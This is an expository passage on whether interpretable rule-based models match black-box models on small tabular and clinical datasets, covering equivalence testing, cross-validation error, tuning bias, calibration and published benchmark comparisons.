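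Published comparisons often fall far short of these numbers. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined papers from a leading medical imaging conference. In the classification papers, the best method led by a median of one point of accuracy, and the median test set had 500 images. In their simulations, supporting a lead of that size took at least eight times as many images. Because papers rarely report how much the models agree, they had to estimate this from other data. A claim that two models match is easier to check if the study states d.

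When one class is rare, there are few examples of it for testing as well as for training. *Interpretable Modelling of a Streptococcal Exposure–Associated Neuropsychiatric Profile in a Pediatric Cohort* (Schiopu, Dobre and colleagues, 2026) tested a logistic regression, a random forest and a boosted-tree model on 29 children, seven of them positive. The AUCs, which measure the share of positive–negative pairs a model ranks correctly, ranged from 0.909 to 0.961. The test set had 154 such pairs (7 × 22), so the best and worst models differed by eight pairs. Each positive child appears in 22 pairs, so a different score for one child could account for the whole gap.

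The test set can be large even when training data is scarce, because a researcher can take a large table, train on a few of its rows and test on the rest. For example, *TabICLv2* (2026) reports an experiment on 220 datasets with 16 rows for training and up to 1,984 for testing. This works for studying how algorithms behave on little data, but a hospital with only 100 records in total cannot get a large test set this way.

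### Error bars from cross-validation

Such a hospital has to use cross-validation, which tests every record but still has only 100 records to test. To measure the resulting error, Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, trained a linear classifier with a true accuracy of about 75% on simulated data and compared its cross-validated score with its accuracy on 10,000 new cases. He combines these simulations with results from brain imaging and suggests expecting errors of about ±15 points with 30 cases, ±10 with 100, ±6 with 300 and ±3 with 1,000. The errors were about as large when he replaced the trained classifier with the best possible one, fixed in advance, so most of the uncertainty came from which cases happened to be in the sample, and a better model would not remove it.

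Many researchers calculate an error bar from the spread of scores across the folds, which wrongly treats each fold as a separate experiment. The folds share most of their training rows, and repeated splits also reuse test rows. With 100 cases and 50 random splits, Varoquaux found that this calculation gave an error bar of ±2.0 points when the real error was ±8.1.

Repeating the splits is still worthwhile. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) held out a fifth of the rows in each of 200 splits. For a stable linear method, the averaged score was as precise as one from a single test set about five times the size of the held-out set, which is as large as the whole table. For less stable methods, the equivalent test set was up to 15 times the size of the held-out set, because averaging over many trained models also cancels some of the random variation between them.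 More splits also helped rank algorithms correctly, but a significance test within one cross-validation run missed most of the real differences, however many splits the researchers added.

### A Bayesian test for equivalence

The Bayesian test that Benavoli and colleagues recommend for a single dataset allows for overlapping folds and can return a verdict of "equivalent". The analyst runs both models on the same folds and records the difference in accuracy on each. If there are n differences with mean x̄ and standard deviation s, the uncertainty about the true mean difference follows a bell-shaped curve (a Student distribution) centred on x̄, with a scale of

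s × √(1/n + test rows / training rows)

The ordinary formula has only the 1/n term. The second term is a rule of thumb for the effect of the overlap, since no unbiased way exists to estimate this effect from the folds. In ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation, n is 100 and the second term is 1/9, which makes the standard error 3.5 times as large. On one of the 54 datasets, two methods differed by 1.94 points on average, with a standard error of 0.16 points under the ordinary formula and 0.55 under the corrected one.

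The analyst then marks a region of practical equivalence (the equivalence margin) and measures how much of the curve lies inside it and how much lies on each side. On a different dataset, the probability was 79% that a method called AODE was better than naive Bayes by more than a point, 13% that it was worse by more than a point, and 9% that the two were equivalent. None of these reaches 95%, so the data do not settle the matter, although a p-value above 5% could have led a reader to call it a tie.

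### Pooling many small datasets

One small dataset rarely shows whether two models perform equally well, but fifty might, because chance errors on separate datasets tend to cancel. If a dataset has 100 test cases and the models disagree on 10% of them, the interval for the difference in accuracy is about ±6 points. For the average difference over 50 such datasets, it is about ±0.9 points, or ±1.4 if the true difference also varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 4 points. Varoquaux considers testing on several datasets the only sound way to develop methods at the sample sizes common in brain imaging.

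Pooling results across datasets shows only how the models compare on average. Rules could beat the black box by 5 points on half the datasets and lose by 5 on the other half, and the average difference would be zero. A stable overall ranking also doesn't make the result on each dataset reliable. *Beyond IID* (2026) found that with fewer splits per dataset, the ranking of models on individual datasets became noticeably less stable, even though the overall ranking held.

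Many benchmarks report average ranks or counts of wins, which ignore the size of the gaps between models. Suppose a rule learner loses to a black box by 0.2 points on every one of 50 tables. It has no wins, yet most people would say the two perform equally well. If it instead wins on 25 tables by 0.2 points and loses on 25 by 10 points, the count is even but the rules are 4.9 points worse on average. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets. LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, had a better average rank than its competitor CatBoost (9.9 against 11.6), but the best model for each dataset had an error on average 8.3% lower than LightGBM's and only 7.6% lower than CatBoost's. Some benchmarks add win rates or Elo ratings, a score borrowed from chess. *fev-bench* (2025) shows that both put models in the same order as average ranks do, so agreement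 among the three is not extra evidence.

Average ranks also depend on which other models are included in the comparison. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) gives an example where A beats B by 30 points on ten datasets and loses by 30 on ten others. The two are even when compared alone. When three more algorithms are added, a common test based on average ranks finds a significant difference between A and B, even though their own results have not changed.

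The signed-rank test avoids that problem because it uses only the two models being compared. It ranks the datasets by the size of the difference and compares the ranks of the wins with those of the losses, so larger differences count for more. *Time for a Change* gives a Bayesian version with a region of practical equivalence. It also describes a hierarchical model that estimates the differences on all datasets together and gives less weight to uncertain ones. The choice between these two methods can change the conclusion. When AODE was compared with a decision tree, the signed-rank version gave a 91% probability that AODE was practically better, while the hierarchical model gave 46%, and a 51% probability that the two were practically equivalent.

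### Tuning and selection

Most algorithms have settings, such as the maximum number of rules or the depth of the trees. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings that each give a true accuracy of 80%, scores each on the same 100 test cases and reports the best. If the models' errors are independent, the best score will be about 87% on average. In practice, the errors overlap, which reduces the inflation but does not remove it.

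Nested cross-validation prevents this by keeping the test rows out of the choice of settings. With 100 patients and five outer folds, the researcher sets aside one fold of 20 and splits the other 80 into smaller folds to compare settings. The researcher then retrains the model with the best settings on all 80 and scores it once on the 20. The chosen settings may differ across the five rounds, so the average score measures the whole procedure, including how well it picks settings from little data. Any other step that uses the labels, such as choosing features or a risk cutoff, should also use only those 80 patients.

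Erickson and colleagues used eight inner folds, and for tables with fewer than 2,500 rows they repeated a three-fold outer split ten times. When they replaced the inner folds with a single held-out set, all the models did worse, and the ranking shifted in favour of those that already average many models. A crude way of choosing settings can therefore favour one model over another even when it is used for both.

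Tuning only one of the models distorts the comparison more. *TabArena* reports an Elo rating of 1292 for the explainable boosting machine, the additive model introduced earlier, when tuned and averaged over several settings. LightGBM scored 1206 with its default settings and 1532 after the same treatment. At these ratings, the tuned additive model would be expected to beat the untuned LightGBM 62% of the time, but the tuned one only 20% of the time. An author who carefully tunes a new rule learner but runs the black box with default settings can therefore report a match that is mostly due to the unequal tuning.

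Picking the best of several methods inflates its score, just as picking the best settings does. Varoquaux took brain scans, scrambled the labels so that no method could truly do better than 50%, and ran almost 50 standard variants of an analysis. With data from 12 scanning sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%, but with four sessions one variant reached 71%. In a comparison, this bias favours whichever type of model has more candidates, so comparing the best of ten rule learners with a single forest makes the rules look better than they are.

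Models can also appear to perform equally well because the features reveal the outcome. In the study of 96 children, four conditions defined the outcome, and the features included measurements used for three of them. When Schiopu and colleagues removed those three features, the AUCs fell from 0.909–0.961 to 0.630–0.792. They concluded that the models had scored high mainly by reconstructing the definition.

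### Calibration

Two models can have the same accuracy and AUC but predict very different risks. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates, so that about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk turn out to be ill. Suppose two models sort patients into the same two groups, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other are ill. The first model is calibrated and gives the groups risks of 80% and 20%, while the second gives 99% and 1%. A doctor who treats anyone with a risk above 5% would leave the second model's low-risk group untreated, although a fifth of those patients are ill.

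The Brier score detects the problem. It is the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for illness, 0 for health). The first model scores 0.16 and the second 0.196, where lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning a model gets the best expected score by giving the true risks. *ScoringBench* (2026) uses proper scoring rules to compare models on samples of at most 3,000 rows.

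Short rules can still be poorly calibrated. If a rule covers five training patients and four of them are ill, the estimated risk is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 99%. Checking calibration also takes many test cases. If ten patients each have a true risk of 20%, the share who turn out to be ill can easily be anywhere from zero to 40%.

### A checklist for claims that rules match a black box

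- Did the authors set an equivalence margin in advance, and does the whole interval for the difference lie inside it?
- How many test cases did they have, how many were in the rarer class, and how many did only one model get right?
- Did both models face the same splits, and do the error bars allow for overlapping folds?
- Did the authors choose settings, features and cutoffs without using the test rows?
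- Did they tune both sides equally and report every model they tried?
- If they pooled datasets, how large were the gaps, including the worst loss for the rules?
- Do the predicted risks match the observed rates?
- How many rules and conditions does the winning rule set have?

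## How do rules compare with conventional black boxes as the training set shrinks?

A learning curve is the most direct test. A researcher takes one table, trains a rule learner and a black box on 20 of its rows, then on 50, 100 and so on, and tests both on held-out rows each time. Comparing results across small and large tables is a weaker test, because the small tables may also have fewer classes or cleaner labels.

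The studies in this section trained every model only on the table at hand. On tables of a few dozen to a few hundred rows, the simple models were usually within a few percentage points of the complex ones. There is less evidence that having few rows causes the gap to narrow, and much of that evidence comes from one-feature rules and equal-weight scores rather than full rule sets.

### One feature against a whole tree

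In *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, Holte (1993) measured how much accuracy a model loses when it can use only one feature. His program, 1R, builds one rule per feature by predicting the most common class for each of the feature's values, then keeps the rule with the fewest training errors. In the pneumonia table, the fever rule classifies seven of the ten patients correctly, the breathlessness rule six and the age rule eight, so 1R would choose "if over 65 then pneumonia".

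Holte compared 1R with C4, a program that grows decision trees, on 16 tables of 47 to 8,124 rows. He trained both on a random two-thirds of each table, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 25 splits. 1R was 5.7 points less accurate than C4 on average, and two tables account for much of that gap. 1R scored 67.6% to C4's 99.2% on chess endgames, and 81.0% to 97.5% on soybean diseases. On the other 14 tables, C4's lead averaged 3.1 points. Holte suspected that the two bad results came from features with few values. For example, a rule based on a yes/no feature can predict only two of the four diseases in the soybean table.

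C4's trees are also readable. In an earlier study that Holte cites, the most accurate trees averaged between 3.5 and 12.4 leaves on the tables the two studies share. His experiment therefore measures how much a few extra conditions improve accuracy, and does not directly test black boxes.

Holte did not break down his results by table size, but his published figures make this possible:

| | 12 tables with 47–435 rows | 4 tables with 3,163–8,124 rows |
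|---|---|---|
| C4's average lead over 1R | 4.5 points | 9.5 points |
| The same, without soybean and chess | 3.4 points | 2.1 points |
| Average gain if 1R had picked its best rule on the test rows | 4.7 points | 0.4 points |

Without the two outliers, 1R does slightly worse on the small tables than on the large ones, so these figures are no evidence that scarcity favours the simpler model. One reason may be that 1R is worse at choosing among its rules when the table is small. The last row gives Holte's figures for the test accuracy of the best rule 1R built, whether or not 1R chose it. On the large tables, 1R nearly always chose well. On a table of 57 labour contracts, it averaged 71.5%, although one of its rules would have scored 87.4%. C4 scored 77.2%. Some of the difference between 1R's average and its best rule is luck, since the best of up to 16 rules on 19 test rows will look better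 than it is. Still, the result fits the earlier argument that a good short rule can exist even when the table is too small to identify it.

A small gap in accuracy can also mean that neither model learned much. In Holte's breast cancer table, always predicting the more common class gives a baseline accuracy of 70.3%. C4 scored 72.0% and 1R scored 68.7%, so 1R was close to C4 but below that baseline.

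*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. If predictive power is measured as the gain in accuracy over always predicting the most common class, 1R achieved 90% of C4's gain on only six of Holte's 16 datasets. But 1R uses only one feature, and Hand's claim may hold for simple models that can use several.

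### Choosing the larger of two objects

Şimşek and Buckmann plotted learning curves for 63 datasets, each with between 13 and 601 objects, such as the 29 islands of the Galápagos. The task is to predict which of two objects ranks higher on some quantity. They first trained each method on every pair from half of the objects and tested it on pairs from the other half. Mean accuracy varied by only 2.2 percentage points across the methods: 0.747 for logistic regression, 0.746 for decision trees grown with the standard program CART, 0.743 for take-the-best, 0.734 for the single best cue and 0.725 for tallying, which gives every cue an equal vote.

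They then added training pairs one at a time without reusing any object, so the pairs were independent. With very few examples, tallying was generally the most accurate method, although it had been the least accurate when trained on half of the objects. Bias-variance theory predicts this reversal. Tallying learns only the direction of each cue, so it improves quickly, but it cannot learn that one cue matters more than another.

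The average curve covers fewer datasets as the number of training pairs grows, because small datasets don't have enough pairs. All 63 datasets contribute to the average at one training pair, 34 at 20 pairs and only 11 at 100 pairs. Changes along the curve therefore partly reflect the change in which datasets are averaged.

The competing models were also weak on small training sets. Şimşek and Buckmann used logistic regression without a penalty on large weights, and dropped the weakest cues when there were fewer examples than cues. Unpenalised regression and single trees both have high variance on small samples. In the experiments of Parpart and colleagues described earlier, a regression with a moderate penalty beat both tallying and take-the-best at every training size. Tallying's lead on small training sets therefore shows that equal weights beat a method that overfits, which is easier than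 beating a well-regularised one.

The 63 datasets also allow a broader comparison of take-the-best and its greedy variant, the two ways to build a rule list described earlier. On 35 datasets, take-the-best was more accurate on at least part of the learning curve and never less accurate. The greedy variant had the same advantage on four, and the curves crossed on two. The methods did not differ on the remaining 22, which happens when the first cue is a continuous measurement. Two houses almost never have exactly the same floor area, so a list that starts with floor area decides nearly every pair by that cue alone.

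None of the five methods combines many trees. *Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (2017) adds random forests, which do, and support vector machines, another flexible method, to the comparison, using 56 datasets. On average, the simple methods were only a few percentage points behind the best algorithm, and on many datasets one of them was the most accurate at some or all training-set sizes.

Of the comparisons here, this one addresses the section's question most directly. Simple rules do well but don't match the black boxes, since a deficit of a few points falls outside a margin of ±1 or ±2. A lead on part of the curve is also weaker evidence than it seems, because when several simple methods are compared at many training sizes, one of them will probably be ahead somewhere by chance. An analyst has to choose a method before seeing the curve and may not choose that one.

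Choosing the right model is also a problem when the outcome is a number. *Simple Regression Models* (2017) reports that on 60 datasets, simple models such as regression with equal weights routinely beat state-of-the-art ones, especially when training sets were small. At least one simple model predicted well on nearly every dataset, but no single one did so on all of them. An analyst with 30 rows therefore gets the full benefit only by knowing which model to use, and 30 rows provide little evidence for choosing it.

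### Scores with small whole-number weights

A point score can be almost as easy to apply as tallying, while giving stronger features more points. Jung and colleagues (2017) proposed a method for building one, called select-regress-and-round, in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*. The analyst selects a few features, fits a penalised logistic regression to them, rescales the weights so that the largest has a chosen size, such as 3, and rounds them to whole numbers. For example, weights of 0.9, 0.4 and −0.2 are rescaled to 3, 1.33 and −0.67, then rounded to 3, 1 and −1.

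Jung and colleagues applied the recipe to judges' decisions about which defendants to release before trial. Decisions based on the resulting scores were about as good as those based on a random forest given all the features, and the basic result held in 22 other domains. Unlike the experiments with CART trees, this is a comparison with a real black box, and it is evidence that rounding and dropping weak features do little harm to a score. Testing whether the scores improve relative to the forest as the training set shrinks requires varying the training size within each domain.

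### Rule learners and ensembles on the same tables

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification*, tested several rule learners alongside random forests and boosted trees on 13 tables of 178 to 102,944 rows. They report the F1 score, which for one class is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's predictions of a class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the model finds. Wang and colleagues averaged F1 over the classes, using five-fold cross-validation. Only three of the 13 datasets have scarce training data by the standard used here. The table below shows those three and two of the larger ones.

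| Table | Rows | Rule list (CORELS) | Decision tree (CART) | Random forest | Boosted trees (XGBoost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 178 | 97.4 | 94.4 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 958 | 98.9 | 94.2 | 98.4 | 99.9 |
| Banknotes | 1,372 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 99.4 | 99.6 |
| Telescope signals | 19,020 | 77.4 | 81.2 | 86.5 | 86.7 |
| Distorted printed letters | 20,000 | 61.1 | 87.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |

CORELS searches for the best possible rule list under a penalty on length. It was about a point or less behind XGBoost on each of the three small tables and between 8 and 56 points behind on the ten larger ones. The ordinary decision tree's average gap to XGBoost grew less, from 3.6 points on the small tables to 6.2 on the larger ones.

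This appears to match the theory's prediction, but the small tables are also the easiest. The tic-tac-toe table lists finished games, and the label is whether the first player has won. Eight rules with three conditions each, one for every winning line, predict the label without error. Few clinical outcomes are so cleanly defined. The letters table has 26 classes, and a short rule list has too few rules to cover them all. The three small tables might still have produced near-ties with ten times as many rows, and the letters table might still have produced a large gap with a tenth as many.

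The small tables also give imprecise results. Wine has 178 rows, so a difference of one point is about two rows. By the test-size formula given earlier, 178 rows are too few to establish equivalence within two points, even if the models disagree on only 5% of cases.

Wang and colleagues' own method, RRL, did better than the older rule learners. It scored 98.2 on wine and 100 on the other two small tables. Its average rank over all 13 tables was 2.77, the same as LightGBM's and close to XGBoost's 2.69. RRL learns rules and adds them up with weights, so several rules can contribute to one prediction. Its more accurate versions contain many rules with small weights, which Wang and colleagues say makes them less interpretable. They suggest reading the rules with large weights first, which helps a reader see the main patterns, but working out a prediction by hand still requires the rest. These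 results show that rules can match boosted trees when there are enough of them, but they are weaker evidence on whether a handful of rules can.

### Two well-known matches

Advocates of readable models often point to a dataset that FICO, an American credit-scoring company, released for a competition in 2018. The task is to use 23 features of people's credit history to predict who will default on a loan. The organisers wanted explanations of black boxes because they assumed that no readable model would be accurate enough. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) presents a single decision tree with seven leaves that is right about 72% of the time on test data.

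| Model | Test accuracy on the FICO table |
|---|---|
| Decision tree with seven leaves | about 72% |
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Support vector machine (flexible version) | 72.7% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% |

The figures below the first row are averages over ten test folds, with a spread of about two points, so the order of the models is uncertain. But very different kinds of model clearly score nearly the same, and none of the black boxes beats logistic regression. The choice of baseline also matters, because someone who compared the tree only with the random forest would conclude that the tree was two points better.

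The FICO table has about 10,000 rows, so its data is not scarce. Noise better explains why rules match black boxes on it, because noise shrinks the differences between models, as the section on near-ties explained. Rudin and colleagues describe the applicants as a particularly difficult group, balanced between those who default and those who repay, and even the best model misclassifies about a quarter of them.

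The FICO dataset's many rows helped make it possible to find such a good seven-leaf tree, and an algorithm would struggle to find one with only 100 applicants. For the 20,302 short rule sets counted earlier, the margin between training error and true error is 25 percentage points with 100 rows and 2.5 with 10,000. The seven-leaf tree comes from a larger set of candidates, so its margins would be wider at both sizes.

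Rudin and colleagues also cite Holte's experiment as evidence that there is no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. His results support the narrower claim that a single feature was often nearly as accurate as a small tree. The tree was still more accurate on all 16 tables, and neither model was a black box.

The other well-known match comes from Tan, Singh and colleagues (2022). *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* introduces FIGS, a method that adds up the outputs of a few small trees, and compares it with other readable models and a random forest of 100 trees. FIGS achieved a higher AUC than the forest on two tables with fewer than 15 splits, or yes/no tests. One table has 30,000 credit records and the other has 6,172 records of people who might reoffend. The models trained on 80% of each table, or about 24,000 and 4,900 rows.

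Both wins therefore used more data than the range considered here covers. FIGS also had its largest advantage over the other readable models on the larger datasets, which Tan and colleagues attribute to its greater flexibility. On the smallest classification dataset, with 768 people tested for diabetes, FIGS did very well with fewer than ten splits but began to overfit as more were allowed.

That result makes the choice of size critical when data is scarce. The graphs show the test AUC for every number of splits, so a reader can see which number worked best for FIGS. An analyst with 614 training rows has to choose the number in advance, usually by cross-validation, which Tan and colleagues note tends to select larger models. On the diabetes data, this would make the analyst more likely to choose a size that overfits. A fixed limit of ten splits would avoid the problem, but an analyst with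 a small dataset can't be sure that ten is the right limit.

Tan and colleagues also averaged 100 FIGS models, each grown on a slightly different sample, with no limit on the number of splits. The averaged model usually had a higher AUC than a single FIGS model. Across their tables, its AUC was on average 0.013 higher than a random forest's and 0.015 higher than XGBoost's. But the averaged model is a black box, because nobody can follow 100 sums of trees. Keeping the model readable therefore usually meant a lower AUC, even though a single FIGS model sometimes beats a random forest.

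### Additive models

Some of the broader claims that readable models match black boxes are about additive models. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven types of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They did 68,500 runs in an extensive search for good settings, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data.

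A trade-off can exist on average without being strict, since it may be absent from many tables. In the TabArena benchmark, a tuned EBM would be expected to beat a tuned boosted-tree program only about 20% of the time. Kruschel and colleagues' conclusion also doesn't transfer to rule sets. An additive model can follow a smooth rise in risk with age, which a rule has to approximate with one or two cutoffs, so short rules may predict less accurately than boosted trees even on a table where additive models match them.

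### Does table size predict which readable model will do best?

Billa and colleagues compared 16 kinds of readable model on 216 tables, 137 with a numeric outcome (regression) and 79 with two classes. Their results can show whether rules predict better than other readable models on small tables, but not how much accuracy readable models lose relative to black boxes, because the study included none.

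The researchers trained each model on half of a table's rows, used a quarter to choose settings and a quarter for testing, and did this in four rotations. They tried up to 50 settings per model and limited ordinary decision trees to six levels, because deeper ones would be hard to read.

For numeric outcomes, the methods ranked in a stable order. The EBM came first, followed by a group containing symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), an additive neural network and a penalised polynomial. Decision trees and plain linear models ranked lowest. When the researchers divided the tables into three groups by number of rows, symbolic regression did exceptionally well on the smallest tables, but its performance relative to the other methods declined as the tables grew.

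The tradeoff between bias and variance explains this result. Symbolic regression penalises long formulas, and Billa and colleagues found that its formulas stayed short even when there were enough rows to support longer ones. Tripling the search time on ten of the larger tables made almost no difference. They concluded that the penalty was probably too strict for large tables. The same penalty plausibly explains the method's success on small tables, where a longer formula would be more likely to fit chance patterns in the sample.

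For two-class outcomes, the methods had almost no clear ranking. The EBM had a slight advantage and naive Bayes, a simple method that treats features as independent, did poorly, but the other methods' scores overlapped. Comparing the smaller half of the tables with the larger half revealed no pattern either. The only clear effect was on tables where one feature separates the classes well. On those, logistic regression ranked higher and ordinary decision trees ranked lower. The trees' drop is a little surprising, since a single test on that feature should suit a tree.

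Billa and colleagues then trained a random forest to predict, from a table's size and other characteristics, how much better one method would do than another. The predictions were useful for numeric outcomes, but for two-class outcomes they were often worse than guessing the average difference. Scoring the models by their predicted risks instead of their yes/no answers did not produce a ranking of the methods either, so the coarseness of yes/no scoring does not explain the result.

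The methods' scores overlap across the 79 tables, but Billa and colleagues report a non-negligible gap between the best and worst method on individual two-class tables, and they advise analysts to train and compare several. With only 100 patients, though, comparing seven methods raises the risk of choosing one that scored well by chance.

GOSDT, the algorithm that produced the seven-leaf FICO tree, searches for the best tree while penalizing size. In the benchmark, its trees had far fewer nodes than ordinary trees and predicted almost as well, but they took up to about a hundred times as long to find. With only a few hundred rows, the search is usually still fast enough, so the main obstacle to a small, accurate tree is a lack of examples rather than computing time.

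## What happens in medicine, where patients or events are few?

Medical researchers usually judge the size of a dataset by its events per variable (EPV), the number of patients in the rarer outcome class divided by the number of candidate features. The hospital described earlier, with 20 complications in 2,000 operations, has an EPV of 2 if it records ten features. Many clinical datasets have a low EPV, and logistic regression generally predicts about as well as black boxes on them. There is less clinical evidence on rules, but single trees and rule lists have usually predicted somewhat worse than both logistic regression and black boxes.

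### Why the rarer outcome counts

Suppose half of all surgical patients have diabetes, and an analyst wants to know whether diabetes is more common among those with complications. With 20 patients who had complications and 1,980 who did not, the 95% interval for the difference in diabetes rates is about ±22 percentage points. Doubling the number of patients without complications leaves it at about ±22 points, while doubling the number with complications narrows it to about ±16.

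The features that an algorithm tries and discards also count as variables, since each gives it another chance to fit noise in the sample. In simulations of patients grouped by hospital, Wynants, Bouwmeester and colleagues found that regression needed at least 10 events per variable (EPV), and up to 50 when the analyst let the data select the variables. EPV understates how many conditions a rule learner tries, because a single variable such as age can be split at 40, 41 or any other year.

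### How many events do different models need?

Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, compared five methods on three groups of patients: 1,282 with head and neck cancer, 1,731 with traumatic brain injury and 3,181 with minor head injury. They copied the records 6 to 20 times to make large artificial cohorts. They then fitted each method to a whole cohort and drew new outcomes from the fitted risks, so every method had one set of outcomes generated by its own kind of model. They trained all five on samples of 200 patients or more and tested them on a held-back half of the cohort.

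The main measure was optimism, the AUC on the training patients minus the AUC on the test patients. In the brain-injury cohort, regression needed 18 to 23 events per variable to bring optimism below 0.01. In the cancer cohort it needed 55 to 127, except when a tree had generated the outcomes. Random forests reached that level only when a forest had generated the outcomes, and they needed 163 events per variable in the brain-injury cohort and 850 in the cancer cohort. Neural networks and support vector machines also needed far more events than regression.

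Optimism is a harsh measure for forests, though. A forest nearly memorises its training patients, so its training AUC is very high however well it predicts new ones. The test AUCs at the largest training size are more informative:

| Model that generated the outcomes | Model tested | Head and neck cancer | Brain injury | Minor head injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Regression | 0.797 | 0.806 | 0.786 |
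| Regression | Single tree | 0.730 | 0.710 | 0.562 |
| Regression | Random forest | 0.784 | 0.744 | 0.728 |
| Forest | Regression | 0.880 | 0.817 | 0.903 |
| Forest | Single tree | 0.822 | 0.684 | 0.666 |
| Forest | Random forest | 0.929 | 0.988 | 0.916 |

Single trees, the models in this study most similar to rule sets, levelled off after relatively few events, but they predicted poorly. In the minor-injury cohort, their AUC usually fell as the sample grew. This may be partly because van der Ploeg and colleagues ran the software on default settings. One tree in that cohort had an AUC of exactly 0.500, the score of a tree that never splits. A more careful method of building trees might have done better, but the study shows that a model can be stable without being accurate.

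Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques*, asked whether a sample-size formula designed for logistic regression also works for ensembles of trees. The formula is

n = exp((−0.508 + 0.259 ln p + 0.504 ln k − ln E) / 0.544)

where p is the share of patients who have the event, k is the number of parameters to estimate, and E is the target error, the average gap between a patient's predicted and true risk. With p = 0.063, k = 10 and E = 0.02, it recommends 1,182 patients, or 7.5 events per variable. Halving the target error takes about 3.6 times as many patients.

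True risks are known only in a simulation. Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues therefore started with the records of 217,216 patients with acute coronary syndromes, 6.3% of whom died in hospital. They fitted each kind of model to these records and treated the fitted risks as the true ones. They then drew 1,000 training samples of each recommended size and measured the error on the remaining patients. The table gives the median error, in percentage points, when the model being tested was the same kind as the one that had generated the outcomes.

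| Training patients | EPV | Target error | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,182 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 1.56 | 2.37 | 6.23 |
| 4,225 | 26.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.49 | 5.70 |
| 15,105 | 95.1 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 1.01 | 5.24 |

Boosting needed roughly 2 to 3.5 times the recommended sample to reach the first two targets. The forest never came close, partly because the software calculated risk as the share of trees that predicted death. Deaths were rare, so most patients got a risk of zero.

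Another set of outcomes was generated by a regression with 320 parameters, including interactions between every pair of features. None of the models under test had the same form as this regression. With 1,182 patients, plain regression had a smaller error than boosting, 2.83 points against 3.06. The two tied at 4,225 patients, about 266 of whom had died, and at 15,105 patients boosting had the smaller error, 2.15 points against 2.35. Bias-variance theory predicts such a crossover, although the differences were small both before and after it.

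The researchers' second dataset, of 54,081 patients with heart failure, had curved relationships between the features and the risk of death. On outcomes generated from those curves, the error of a regression with straight lines fell only from 4.3 points with 2,922 patients to 4.0 with 10,448. Boosting improved only from 3.6 to 3.3. An additive model, a regression with a flexible curve for each continuous feature, improved from 2.8 to 1.5. It had the advantage of matching the process that generated the outcomes, but the result shows how much a readable model can gain from fitting curves where the relationships are curved.

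When a boosted model had generated the outcomes on this dataset, boosting met the first two of three targets without extra patients. The formula had already allowed for 44 parameters from only 17 features, because each curve uses several. Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues suggest inflating k in this way when planning a study with boosting. Their smallest sample was 1,182 patients, so the simulations do not cover cohorts of a hundred.

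### Published comparisons with logistic regression

Simulated outcomes may be simpler than real ones. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers 71 studies that used both logistic regression and machine learning on real clinical data. The studies had medians of 1,250 patients, 19 candidate features and 8 events per variable.

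The reviewers rated a comparison as having a high risk of bias if its validation was unsound or if the two sides differed in which features they considered, whether they selected features beforehand, how they handled continuous features, or whether they corrected for a rare outcome. A comparison got the same rating if any of these problems could not be ruled out. The reviewers compared AUCs on the scale ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)), which has no upper limit.

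| Risk of bias | Comparisons | Average advantage of machine learning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 145 | 0.00 | −0.18 to 0.18 |
| High | 137 | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.47 |

If regression has an AUC of 0.75, an advantage of 0.34 on this scale gives machine learning an AUC of 0.81. Machine learning had a clear lead only in the comparisons with possible flaws. The most common flaw was in validation, which was biased or unclear in 48 of the 71 studies. Some researchers, for example, tuned settings or selected features on all the data, including the test patients. This tends to inflate the measured performance of flexible models most, because they can fit those patients more closely.

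The result for low-risk comparisons does not show that machine learning and regression perform equally well. If regression has an AUC of 0.75, the interval for machine learning's average AUC runs from 0.71 to 0.78. The average also mixes readable models with black boxes, because Christodoulou and colleagues counted single classification trees as machine learning. The trees did worse than the other machine-learning methods, so the black boxes alone may have been slightly ahead of regression.

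For the same reason, the review gives little support to rule sets. Its evidence favours readable additive models such as logistic regression, in which each of 19 modest risk factors can shift the prediction a little, whereas a short rule list ignores most of them. Its results for trees are, if anything, evidence against rules.

Another objection is that the black boxes may have been poorly tuned, and that better tuning might have put them ahead. For the most common algorithms, at least half of the studies did not make clear how the researchers chose the settings, and some may have used defaults. But the regressions were often basic too. Only seven studies clearly examined whether a feature's effect was curved, and 63 did not mention interactions between features. The studies also predate pretrained networks such as TabPFN, which a 2026 clinical benchmark tested.

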